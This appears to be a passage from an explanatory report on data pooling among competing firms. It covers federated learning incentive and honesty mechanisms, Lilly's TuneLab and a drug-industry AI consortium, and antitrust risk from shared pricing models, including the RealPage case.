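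The equal-gain contract also fits most data pools poorly. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of federated learning between competitors, notes that all members normally receive the same final model. This resembles full sharing, which B rejects. To use the contract, an operator would have to hold copies of everyone's records and give members different amounts, or give them models of different quality.

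Firms of equal size avoid the problem. If A and B each had 250,000 records, full sharing would be the equal-gain contract and would raise both firms' profits by 50 percent. Kuo and colleagues similarly heard in interviews that collaborations tend to form only among organisations of similar size.

### A test on hotel bookings

To estimate the gains with real data, Colin-Mourre and colleagues used records from the hotel-booking website Expedia. They drew 500,000 records at random from a public set of more than 38 million and kept the roughly 41,000 in which the customer made a booking. Expedia had sorted its hotels into 100 groups by features such as price and star rating. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict which group a customer would book from. They counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the model's top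 one, three or five guesses. They used the model's success rate at different amounts of training data as P(N).

They then divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms of different sizes and calculated the profits under the equal-gain contract, with r = 1 and no outside firms. The gain was 8 percent in the worst case, with two firms of very unequal size and an easy prediction task. It reached 68 percent with several firms of similar size and the hardest task.

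These profits were calculated, and no real customer chose between the firms. All the records came from one website, so the imaginary firms held the same kind of data. Real rivals' records differ in content as well as number, and one firm may have better engineers. Customers may also care more about price or brand than about the quality of recommendations.

The model also covers only one moment in time. A small firm that improves may later attract more customers and collect more data from them, which could make a large firm more reluctant to share than the formula implies. The contract depends on knowing P(N), and measuring it means training many models on different amounts of data. Before the firms share anything, none of them has enough records to measure P at the size of the full pool.

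### Why members may break away

The equal-gain contract leaves every firm better off than it would be without sharing. But with three or more firms, some may do better by leaving and sharing only among themselves. Tang and colleagues call an exchange stable if no group of firms could all gain by leaving this way. They assume that the remaining firms would respond by sharing everything with each other.

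Stable data exchanges are easier to achieve when competition is fiercest. If all customers go to the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists, although it may shut some firms out. Suppose that two of three similar firms share all their data with each other and split the market. The third could offer one of them all its data in return for a little data, but it would still be less accurate than that firm and have no customers, so it has nothing to gain.

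If customers instead divide themselves in proportion to quality, the same offer breaks up the original pair. The firm that accepts it becomes the most accurate of the three and gets more than half the market, and the outsider gets a small share. Tang and colleagues prove that, with three or more identical firms and a proportional rule much like the one above, every possible exchange has some group of firms that would do better to leave.

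Full sharing comes closest to being stable. In a large market with the simplest version of the rule, no group that left could raise every member's market share by more than about 21 percent. The cost of moving to a new pool might be enough to keep firms from leaving. Sharing also becomes stable if every coalition splits its revenue equally among its members, but rivals that did this would have little reason to compete.

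### When pooling lowers the price

Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume fixed prices, which is reasonable for a booking site because the hotels set them. In other industries, better models let all firms produce more, and the price falls. Tong and Manea (2026) study this possibility in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, with robotics as their main example. Robots in warehouses and factories produce data as well as output, and this data makes later robots more productive.

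The basic model has two identical firms and two periods. Each firm buys K robots in the first period. In the second, productivity is η(K) if each firm learns only from its own robots and η(2K) if they pool their data. The learning curve η keeps rising but gradually flattens. If the price is fixed, pooling always raises the firms' combined profit. But the firms buy fewer robots in the first period than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores how much its data will help the other.

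Now suppose that the price falls as total output rises, and that neither firm can change its number of robots. Each firm earns half of the industry's revenue, so pooling pays only if the extra output increases that revenue. If pooling raises output by 10 percent and the price falls by 5 percent, revenue rises by 4.5 percent. If the price falls by 20 percent instead, revenue drops by 12 percent, and both firms would have earned more by not pooling.

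Economists call demand elastic when a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by more than 1 percent, and inelastic when sales rise by less. In this model, pooling data raises the firms' profits when demand is elastic. When demand is inelastic, pooling lowers their profits, even though neither firm gains an advantage over the other.

Tong and Manea also used a computer to solve a fuller version, in which the firms choose how many robots to buy in both periods, for three kinds of market:

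- Where the market easily absorbs extra output, pooling paid, and its benefit even grew slightly with more competitors.
- In a maturing market, more competitors gradually eroded the benefit.
- Where extra output makes the price collapse, pooling lost money however many firms there were.

The proof covers only firms with fixed numbers of robots, and the computer results use only three illustrative demand curves. The model assumes that all firms are identical, and the study doesn't test it against data from a real industry. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that pooling will help firms everywhere.

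Tong and Manea argue that governments should not order data sharing across the board, and that sharing is least likely to help with necessities, because demand for them is usually inelastic. But their model counts only the firms' profits. Pooling would give buyers more of a necessity at a lower price, so it could benefit the public even if it reduced the firms' profits.

### Free riding and hidden data

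Even when pooling is worthwhile, each member has a reason to contribute less than it could, because collecting and labelling data costs money and a member that contributes little still gets the shared model. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) analyses this as a game in which each member weighs its own costs against the benefit of a better model. Some members free-ride while others overspend, and the total cost can be far higher than under full cooperation. The paper proposes paying each member the cost of the data it contributes, which requires someone to fund the payments.

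Members can also hide data they already have. A firm that declares only some of its records still trains its own model on all of them, while its rivals receive less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that hiding data never benefits a firm under their best equal-gain contract, as long as each extra record improves precision by less than the one before.

The earlier example shows why. If B declares only 300,000 of its 400,000 records, its lead over A appears smaller. The contract then gives A about 23,000 records instead of 15,000 to keep pace, and B's profit falls from 0.364 to 0.358.

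In the hotel data, extra records did not always bring diminishing returns, so the proof did not strictly apply. Firms still had very little to gain by lying. One dishonest firm could gain at most 0.038 percent, and when two firms under-reported, the most either could gain was about 1.4 percent. To prevent exaggeration, the contract relies instead on firms having to hand over the records they declare, though a firm could try to hand over fake ones.

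A member of a federated pool can also free-ride by pretending to train and sending back an update that imitates the shared model. Some detection systems look for suspicious patterns in each member's weight changes over time. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) shows that one such system can miss a member that trains honestly at first and stops later, because its earlier honest updates mask the change. The study proposes a method that checks for free riders in each round, but like any check on individual updates, it conflicts with secure aggregation.

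### Bad data and sabotage

Rewarding members for the amount of data they provide can lower the quality of that data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*. Under some scoring rules, a member can earn more by submitting the same records twice. A member can also add noise to its data so that the others benefit less. Scoring the trained model on a test set helps only if members don't know the set's contents, since otherwise they can drop records that don't suit the test.

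In Sim and colleagues' scheme, a trusted mediator keeps a secret test set and measures how much each member's data improves predictions on it, both alone and when added to every possible group of other members. A weighted average of these improvements determines the member's reward. A member whose data largely repeats what others provide earns less, which seems fair.

One proof shows that honesty gives each member of a data pool the highest expected reward if the others are honest too. It assumes that the pool's operator has a secret test set, that all members agree on the same Bayesian model (a type that works directly with probabilities), and that no firm poses as several members. It does not cover the way most large models are trained. In many pools, the secret test set would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the operator would need good data from outside the pool.

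Another approach compares members' submissions with one another. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) tests whether two samples are statistically similar, to discourage members from submitting made-up data, including data generated by AI. When all members' data comes from the same statistical distribution, no member gains by lying if the others are honest. But pools are most useful when members' records cover different cases, and an honest firm with unusual data could then appear to be cheating.

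Competitors may even want to make the shared model worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models a firm whose reward rises when its own estimate is accurate and when its rivals' estimates are not. Suppose three firms want to know the average of some quantity, and one adds 30 to the figure it sends in. The shared average is then 10 too high, and only the dishonest firm knows to subtract 10.

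If every firm reasons this way, the distortions can become so large that collaboration is useless. Dorner and colleagues propose making firms pay when their reports look suspicious compared with the others'. If everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out, so honest firms still want to join. In tests on handwriting and Twitter data, these payments made honesty the better choice.

Real pools mostly rely on simpler protections. Every project that Kuo and colleagues heard about operated under legal contracts, which covered things like data quality and penalties for violations. Only one project had its contributions scored by a formal method, which academics ran separately from the members' own system. Contracts may well be enough among a few established firms that expect to work together again, but penalties deter only misconduct that someone can detect.

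### Privacy settings as a way to hold back

A firm can contribute all its records and still hold back by adding a lot of random noise to them. The noise protects the people and businesses in the data, and differential privacy measures how strong that protection is. But noise makes the data less useful to the pool's other members. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when each member chooses how much noise to add.

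In their model, each member has one number, and together they want to estimate the average in the wider population. With k members, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its likely error, is

σ²/k + (2/k²) · Σ 1/ε_i²

where σ² is the variance of a single member's number. The privacy setting ε_i is lower when member i adds more noise. The member bears the whole privacy cost of a higher setting but shares the gain in accuracy with everyone else, so it adds too much noise.

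In an example with three identical members and σ² = 1, members who decide for themselves choose ε of about 0.76, while a planner minimizing the total loss from error and reduced privacy across all three would choose 1.10. The members' choice gives a variance of about 1.5 and a total loss of 6.72, compared with 0.9 and 5.95 for the planner's. Without pooling, the total loss would be only 3, so the example shows how individual choices raise the total loss in a pool that members would have no reason to join.

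The problem grows with the number of members. A very large pool in which members choose their own noise can keep everyone only if each member's loss of privacy falls faster than 1/√n as the number of members, n, grows. That is possible when secure aggregation hides each contribution among the rest, but not when every new member is another potential source of leaks.

Most of the loss disappears if the operator sets one privacy level for all members and leaves firms free to join or stay out. The total cost and the accuracy then come within a constant factor of the best possible, so the gap doesn't widen as the pool grows. Real firms hold far more than one number each, but the result suggests that an operator should not let members choose their own noise levels.

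### Judging a partner's data before seeing it

All these calculations assume that the firms know roughly what the others' data is worth. A firm wants to know this before it pays for lawyers and computing, but it may need to see the data to find out. Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this a circular dilemma in *Should We Combine Our Data?* and examine how much two firms can learn about the data's value without revealing individual records.

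A company may want to improve its spam filter with another company's labelled emails. If the first company labels all unwanted advertising as spam and the second labels only fraud, their data conflicts. Each company's filter might work perfectly on its own emails, but no single filter could work on both sets. The way records are selected can cause a similar problem. A screening clinic may hold mainly records of patients it did not refer for further tests, while a diagnostic centre holds only records of patients who were referred. Neither can learn whom to refer from its own records alone.

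The proposed test distinguishes between two cases. Either some model of an agreed type fits both data sets without mistakes, or every such model makes at least t mistakes on the combined data. A smaller t makes the test more sensitive. A trusted third party can easily run the test by counting the best model's mistakes, adding a little noise to protect individual records, and announcing the result. The smallest workable t is then about 1/ε, however complicated the model is.

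Without a third party, the required t depends on the type of model. For a model that applies a single cutoff, such as referring every patient above a certain score, t must be at least about (log log m)/ε, where m is the number of possible scores. Haghifam and colleagues found a method that nearly achieves this. The extra requirement is small because log log m grows extremely slowly. With a million possible scores and base-2 logarithms, it is a little over 4. However, the firms have to exchange several messages. If each sends only one, t grows with log m, which is about 20 in this example.

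Models that weigh d features together do worse. For some kinds of data, the number of mistakes, t, must be at least about d · log(m/d)/ε, where m is now the number of possible combinations of features. The paper's method needs t to be roughly d³ · log m/ε. Collecting more records doesn't lower the minimum, but it does make the minimum a smaller fraction of the data. Large firms could therefore still use such a test, while small firms, which have more reason to pool, might find it too crude.

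Even a successful test would guarantee nothing when the best model makes some mistakes but fewer than t, which must be common with real data. The test also detects only conflict, so a partner whose records merely duplicated the firm's own would pass, although pooling with it would add nothing.

A trusted third party avoids most of these difficulties, and every deployed project that Kuo and colleagues studied had a single trusted coordinator. But firms may not trust even a development partner at the start. Several teams had to build their trial versions using only public data. One fraud-detection researcher used typical industry fraud rates because the company he was working with would not reveal its own.

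## What members give and get in consortia and accelerator networks

Before firms pool their data, they need a contract that settles who may use the trained model, who owns it and what a member keeps after leaving. TuneLab (Lilly's accelerator network) and the AI Structural Biology Network (a consortium of drug companies) have very different terms. Neither has published its full contract, so outsiders must rely on information sheets, announcements and press reports.

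### TuneLab's terms

TuneLab launched in September 2025. Its models predict properties that help determine whether a molecule could become a drug, such as how well it dissolves and whether it is likely to be toxic. Schrödinger, which offers TuneLab inside its own design software, lists more than 30 such predictions for small molecules and more than 15 for antibodies on its page *Advance Preclinical Drug Discovery with Lilly TuneLab in LiveDesign*. Without these predictions, a biotech would have to make each molecule and test it in the laboratory.

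Lilly trained the models on results from hundreds of thousands of molecules. It says the data cost more than $1 billion, according to Fierce Biotech, but that figure is a poor guide to the data's value to any one biotech.

Biotechs get access in exchange for contributing their own data. The most detailed public terms are in the July 2026 edition of Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program*, an information sheet from a laboratory-software company that distributes TuneLab. Each company must train the models on at least 1,000 "experimental endpoints" a year. An endpoint is one measured property of one molecule, so 200 molecules with five measurements each would be enough. An antibody company must supply measurements of at least one property for 125 antibodies. Old results count, so the requirement is easier to meet for a biotech that already has a few years of laboratory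 work behind it.

Lilly decides who joins. Applicants need at least one preclinical programme (work done before human trials) on a small molecule or an antibody, and each must sign what Revvity Signals calls a "Models Sharing" agreement with Lilly. They also submit the written protocols for their measurements. In the April edition of the same sheet, Revvity Signals said Lilly would compare these protocols with its own and decide whether the data was compatible. TuneLab also reviews summary statistics about each partner's data, but Schrödinger says this review does not require access to molecular structures or individual results.

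About a dozen startups had joined TuneLab at its launch, BioPharma Dive reported. By June 2026 it had about 100 partners, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* interview with David Ricks, Lilly's chief executive. The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery enters AI collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026) describes a deal with the software company Benchling as giving more than 1,300 biotechs access to TuneLab, but that figure is the size of Benchling's customer base. Those customers must still sign terms and contribute data before they can use the models, as Trivedi explains in *Lilly TuneLab pharma-powered AI models now in Benchling*.

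Lilly pays or selects other companies to run TuneLab. Tamarind Bio now hosts the part that produces predictions, and Rhino Federated Computing, a startup, has run the federated training since the launch. Lilly therefore does not run the exchange of updates itself. But partners did not choose Rhino, which has more reason to please Lilly than to please any one partner.

Revvity Signals is one of several software companies that put Lilly's models inside programs chemists already use. Its deal with Lilly dates from 9 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Revvity and Lilly Unite to Democratize AI Drug Discovery for Biotechs* (2026). Lilly does not charge for access, but applicants through Revvity must already license the company's software. They get extra licences free for one year and a starter pack of tokens for running the models, and they can buy more tokens.

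The deal with Chai Discovery, an AI company, runs in the opposite direction. Since June 2026, selected TuneLab partners have had a free trial of Chai's software for designing miniproteins (very small proteins). They need a separate licence from Chai to develop or test the resulting designs further. Other AI companies can therefore also use TuneLab to find customers.

Some partners get different terms. insitro, which specialises in machine learning for drug discovery, is building new models with Lilly on Lilly's data. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised insitro, announced that these models would be available to insitro, Lilly and both companies' partners. Lilly wanted insitro's skills, which probably gave insitro more bargaining power than a biotech with 200 molecules would have.

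### The consortium's terms

In the AI Structural Biology Network, only the companies that train a model receive it and own its weights, so AstraZeneca, though a member, has no automatic right to the OpenFold3 model. According to Apheris, the companies' contracts separate the intellectual property each company brings ("background") from what the project creates ("foreground").

The network's second project, AISB Bind, is the four-company effort to predict how small molecules bind. Chemists could use its model to search large virtual collections for promising molecules and then improve the best ones. Between them, the four companies contribute protein structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind or act, and results from automated screens that test many molecules for activity.

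This mixture makes it harder to say what a fair contribution would be. TuneLab's entry requirement of 1,000 measurements is crude but clear. There is no obvious way to weigh a protein structure, which can take months of laboratory work, against one result from an automated screen. Apheris has not published a minimum contribution for Bind or a formula for comparing what each company brings.

Apheris supplies the software, plans the projects and arranges the contracts. It has no drug programmes that compete with those of its members, so it is a more neutral operator than a company Lilly hires. Members can expect to pay for computing, licences and sometimes sponsored research, but the amounts are not public.

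The OpenFold3 run required so much data and computing from each company that few small biotechs could join this consortium instead of TuneLab. Their realistic alternatives to TuneLab are public models and commercial software.

| Term | TuneLab | AI Structural Biology Network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contribution | 1,000 measurements a year for small molecules, through Revvity Signals | Not public |
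| Who admits members | Lilly | Not public |
| Who runs the training | Rhino, selected by Lilly | Apheris |
| Who receives the model | Lilly and its partners, who use it through hosted software | The companies in that project |
| Who owns the weights | Not public | The companies in that project |
| Later improvements | Partners get updated models while they take part | Companies must join the next project; rights to updates of a finished model are not public |
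| What a leaver keeps | Not public | Not public |

The two sets of terms suggest different purposes. A presentation by Rhino Federated Computing puts consortia such as the AI Structural Biology Network under the heading "rising tides float all boats". It lists TuneLab separately, as an example of "new product dissemination", and Lilly does run TuneLab much like a product.

### Whether TuneLab makes small companies more equal

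Daniel Skovronsky, Lilly's chief scientific officer, said at the launch that TuneLab "was created to be an equalizer" for smaller companies. This could mean that small companies do better with TuneLab than without it or, much less plausibly, that they close some of the gap with Lilly.

A biotech with a few hundred molecules cannot train a good model of toxicity from its own results. TuneLab gives it a model that draws on decades of Lilly's research, in return for data it may already have. Lilly estimates that more than 90 percent of participants will benefit, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*. Lilly sponsors the platform, but it seems right that most participants will benefit.

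A gap with Lilly remains because Lilly keeps some of its best tools to itself. Its scientists have models beyond those in TuneLab, though Schrödinger may well be right that they use the TuneLab models every day. The Pharma Letter reports that Chai is building a model exclusively for Lilly, trained on Lilly's data. Lilly has also built a supercomputer with 1,016 advanced Nvidia chips, and Nvidia says that only "select models" from it will reach TuneLab. Skovronsky promised smaller companies only "some of the same AI capabilities".

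Lilly also gains from every partner. If all 100 contributed the minimum for small molecules, the shared models would learn from 100,000 new measurements a year. At 200 molecules per partner, as in Revvity Signals' example, these measurements would cover 20,000 molecules a year, at most about a tenth of the number Lilly started with. The variety of the molecules may matter more than their number. Circle Pharma, one of the first partners, works on macrocycles (large ring-shaped molecules), and data from a company like this could train the models on chemistry that Lilly has studied less.

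Partners also receive the improved models, but Lilly can use them on more projects. If better predictions save $200,000 per drug programme, a biotech with one programme saves that amount, while a company with 40 saves $8 million. The biotech may still gain more relative to its size, and if it is short of money, the saving could decide whether it survives.

Drug Discovery News also objects that TuneLab could become a standard way to judge early drug candidates, which would give Lilly quiet influence over what other companies develop and draw biotechs closer to it. Ricks told the *Financial Times* that the arrangement is "like the App Store" for scientists (The Irish Times, *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists*, 2026). The comparison also helps his critics, since Apple sets the rules of its store and developers have complained about them for years.

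Partners probably depend only mildly on the models themselves. A chemist enters a molecule as a line of text and gets back a list of predicted properties, and other programs can do the same job. Revvity Signals offers competing models in the same software. A partner that leaves TuneLab keeps its own data and can use it to fine-tune a public model.

Lilly's other roles could create a stronger dependence. Through the wider Catalyze360 scheme, Lilly may also be a biotech's investor and landlord, and it may later want to buy the biotech's drug. Nisha Nanda, who heads Catalyze360, told BioPharma Dive that its aim is to be "the partner of choice". One early TuneLab partner, Superluminal Medicines, also has a drug-discovery deal with Lilly worth up to $1.3 billion, according to *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025). The deal shows that a biotech can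 have a lot at stake in its relationship with the sponsor. It isn't evidence that TuneLab pushes partners into closer ties with Lilly, because the companies signed it a few weeks before TuneLab's launch and kept it separate.

Large companies can join more than one consortium, so if one pool turns out badly, they have another. AbbVie, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson are all in AISB Bind, and AWS also lists them as members of another consortium, FAITE, which uses Rhino's software. A small biotech may not have enough data or staff to take part in more than one.

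Biotechs already have much of the data needed to test whether TuneLab helps them, because they go on to make and measure many of the molecules they run through it. They could compare those measurements with predictions from TuneLab and from the best alternative, such as a public model fine-tuned on their own results. Testing whether the gap with Lilly is closing would require running Lilly's private models on the same molecules, which only Lilly could arrange. The tests would also need repeating as partners' data accumulates, to show whether Lilly or the biotechs gain more from that data.

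Measuring dependence on Lilly would require different figures: how much accuracy companies lose when they leave, what they pay once free periods end, and whether they sell drug rights to Lilly more often or more cheaply than similar companies do. Comparing partners with outsiders would mislead because Lilly picks its partners, so it would be fairer to compare companies that joined early with approved companies that joined later. None of these figures appears to be public. For now, TuneLab looks like good value for many small biotechs, but there is little reason to think it makes them Lilly's equals.

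### The clauses that matter most

Companies can't rely on settled legal practice to fill gaps in these contracts. Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), which uses TuneLab as its example of a shared model, finds "no established answers" on who owns the improvements or what rights partners have in a model their data helped train. Goodwin sells advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but its list of questions is useful.

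A clause on permitted purposes limits what others may do with a member's contribution. A biotech might be happy to improve toxicity predictions for every partner but object if Lilly used the improved model to build a private one. Ricks has confirmed that Lilly's scientists use the shared models. It is not public whether Lilly may also sell them or build private models from them.

The sponsor also needs limits on how partners use its model. A partner could run TuneLab on a million molecules and train its own model to imitate the predictions, gaining much of the benefit of Lilly's data without contributing any more of its own. Goodwin advises model owners to cover this in the contract and to explicitly forbid reverse engineering, which trade secret law does not otherwise prevent.

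Members also need warranties, which are promises that each company has the right to use its data for training. A biotech may have produced some of its results with a university or under contract to another drug company, and those agreements may not allow it to use the results to train a shared model. Goodwin warns that if a model's training data was not properly licensed, companies that relied on the model could find their drug-development decisions and regulatory filings compromised. The contract should also state who pays for any resulting losses. In a network of 100 partners, a small company's warranty may offer very little protection, since the company could not cover the losses of the other 99. The warranties that TuneLab and the consortium require are not public.

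Ownership is clearer in the consortium than in TuneLab, where it is not publicly known who owns a model that Lilly built and 100 partners have improved. But the consortium's joint owners still have a good deal to negotiate. One owner might want to license the model to a biotech it works with, and the others might object. A second project could also build on the first one's model. If AISB Bind did this, its four companies would presumably need permission from Astex and Takeda, which helped train the first model but are not part of Bind.

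The model's outputs may be worth far more than the model. If a biotech uses TuneLab to choose a molecule that becomes a successful drug, it will not want Lilly to claim a share. Drug Discovery News reports that access comes with "no intellectual property requirements", which suggests that Lilly makes no such claim. This is probably the most favourable term TuneLab offers. A careful biotech would still want this term in writing, along with a promise that Lilly will not use its patents to block a drug the model helped find. Goodwin calls the scope of such a promise one of the most contested points in these deals.

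Audit rights let one party check whether another is keeping to the contract. Lilly can examine TuneLab partners' protocols, and TuneLab reviews their summary statistics, but no public term lets a partner inspect how Lilly or the training host handles that partner's updates. The consortium gives its members more control, since each company decides which computations may run on its data. Apheris also says the models undergo simulated attacks designed to extract confidential data, but there is no public information on whether a member can bring in its own expert to repeat those tests.

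The exit clause matters most to a company that has already contributed data. Goodwin points out that the data's influence on the model persists even if the contract requires the other members to delete the original files. The contract can still restrict how they use the model afterwards. It can also let the departing company keep using the last version it helped to train, which would be a fair return for its data. Continued access would be more contentious after a takeover. If one of Lilly's competitors bought a TuneLab partner, Lilly would probably want to end the partner's access just when the new owner wanted to keep it.

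A member that leaves the consortium after a project ends should have a strong claim to keep the model, as a co-owner. A member that withdraws midway is in a weaker position, because it may have trained the model for weeks without receiving the finished version.

The sponsor can also leave. Eli Lilly warns investors that it cannot guarantee it will carry out its plans for TuneLab, though listed companies routinely give such warnings. A biotech that relies on the models would want several months' notice if Lilly withdrew and a copy of the models to keep. Lilly has not publicly promised either.

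## Antitrust risk from sharing information among competitors

Competition works partly because firms do not know what their rivals will do next. A hotel that does not know what the hotel next door will charge in August may keep its own price low to be safe. If it knew that its neighbour planned to charge more, it could do the same, and the two would not need to discuss it. Firms that pool data can gain this kind of knowledge even if none of them sees another's records, because a model trained on everyone's data can reveal it.

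The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background paper for competition authorities, lists three things firms need to keep prices high together: a common understanding of what to charge, a way to notice when a firm undercuts that price, and a credible threat to punish any firm that does. Information about rivals helps with all three.

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a month at $100 each. Each unit costs $80 to make, so the firm earns $20,000 a month. If it cuts its price to $95 and sells 1,600 units, it earns $24,000. Once its rival matches the cut and sales fall back to 1,000, it earns $15,000. If the rival takes three months to notice, the firm earns an extra $12,000 before its profit falls. If the rival can match the cut the same day, the firm has no reason to make it.

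Sharing information can raise prices even when competitors have no secret deal. Denmark once published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. According to the OECD, average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and Denmark later dropped the reporting requirement.

### How a pool can lead to higher prices

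Competitors can use a data pool as cover for exchanging sensitive information. Members have to meet to agree on formats, test sets and schedules, and someone may mention next year's prices or a plan to leave a market. The operator's staff may also tell one member what they have seen in another's records.

A model trained on pooled data can also reveal competitors' sensitive information through its outputs. Suppose three firms pool their prices and the model reports only the average, which is $100. A firm that charges $94 can work out that the other two charge $103 on average. If the pool had only two members, each could work out the other's price exactly. Most models give less direct answers, but a member can ask thousands of questions, such as how many customers in a particular district would accept a given price. Extracting individual records is harder, but a good estimate of a rival's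 position may be enough to weaken competition.

A shared model can lead competitors to raise prices together even if it never reveals one firm's data to another. For example, a landlord with 100 flats at $2,000 a month collects $200,000. If it alone raises the rent by 5 percent and loses eight tenants, its income falls to $193,200. If its competitors raise their rents too and it loses only two tenants, its income rises to $205,800. A model trained on periods when many landlords raised rents together may predict the smaller loss and recommend the increase to all of them. Each landlord is then following advice that seems good for its own building, without knowing the others' rents.

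There is some evidence that pricing software can raise prices even without secret data. The OECD cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose only where local rivals also used them.

### Agreements under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms that independently match each other's public prices do not break it, because they have no agreement. Members of a data pool can hardly deny having an agreement, since they have signed contracts. A dispute is more likely to be about what they agreed to do and whether it harmed competition.

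Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, restrict output or divide up markets as illegal per se, which means that firms cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did no harm or that they had good reasons for it. The equal-gain contract holds members' relative market shares fixed, so firms in a pool that used it might have to explain why they were not dividing up a market.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The firms can then point to the agreement's benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that the firms could have achieved them in a less harmful way. A drug consortium would much prefer this test, because it could present evidence that its model helps chemists find medicines.

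Exchanging information without a price-fixing agreement generally falls under the rule of reason, according to the OECD. The US government has argued in recent court filings that such an exchange can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by itself. The exchange can also serve as evidence of a price-fixing agreement, to which the per se rule would apply.

Rivals can coordinate through a company they all deal with, without dealing with each other directly. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the company is the hub and its contracts with the rivals are the spokes. US courts generally also look for a "rim", an understanding among the rivals themselves. A landlord that buys pricing software because it works well has only a spoke, while one that buys it on the understanding that its competitors will all follow the same recommendations is much closer to having a rim.

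### RealPage

RealPage is the closest thing to a test case for data pools, because it trained its models on competing landlords' private records. The Texas company is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for ordinary apartment buildings. It in effect ran a vendor pool with the landlords as members.

Two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage took these records from landlords' property management software. It used landlords' data both to train models and to calculate recommended rents while the software was running. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew.

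The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies in January 2025. They made three claims:

- The landlords and RealPage unlawfully agreed to share and use competitively sensitive information.
- By agreeing to use the software, landlords aligned the way they set rents.
- RealPage used its huge store of landlords' data to monopolise, or try to monopolise, the market for this kind of software.

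The first two claims fall under Section 1 and the third under Section 2, which covers monopolies. The complaint also alleges that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. Some of the software's features allegedly favoured higher rents. For instance, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

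In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that treats training a model and using it differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets these limits:

| | Training the models | Running the software |
|---|---|---|
| Competing landlords' private data | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions |
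| Competing landlords' private rent data | Allowed, under the same conditions, for only one model, which predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions |
| Location | No finer than a state for the three existing models; nationwide only for new ones | RealPage may not use models that break these limits |

RealPage's settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice lets it train its rent-pricing models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old. The department chose 12 months because that is the most common length of a US lease, and only about 7 percent of leases are longer. RealPage must retrain any model whose training data breaks the settlement's rules.

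As an exception, if a new building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with another owner's data. That data must come from a different urban area, and RealPage may not use it for several competing owners in the same area.

RealPage must also let landlords reject any recommendation, and it may not reward them for accepting one or host discussions of pricing strategies. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

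The settlement allows competitors' private data to shape a model's weights as long as the data is at least 12 months old and the model cannot pick out local markets. This is mildly encouraging for data pools, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes the terms as specific to this industry and starts from the principle that firms should not use insight from competitors' private data to set prices. Firms in another pool could not assume they were safe just because they followed the 12-month rule.

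A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage then argued that the settlement made the states' claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to dismiss the states' case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Illinois and eight other states are still suing.

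The U.S. Department of Justice has also pursued the landlords. In July 2026, it proposed a settlement with one of them, Willow Bridge, and again alleged that RealPage aligned landlords' prices by both training and running its software on their shared private data.

Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court had not decided who was right.

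A jury in the District of Columbia was due to hear a similar case in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements therefore show what authorities and companies will accept, but not whether training a shared model on rivals' data is illegal.

### Agri Stats and Gibson v. Cendyn

The Agri Stats case raises similar concerns about a much older kind of data sharing. Agri Stats collected detailed figures on costs, prices and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their performance. The US government sued in 2023, alleging that the reports helped processors raise prices and limit supply. By May 2026 there was a proposed settlement, which the OECD cites as an example of how to design remedies for information sharing.

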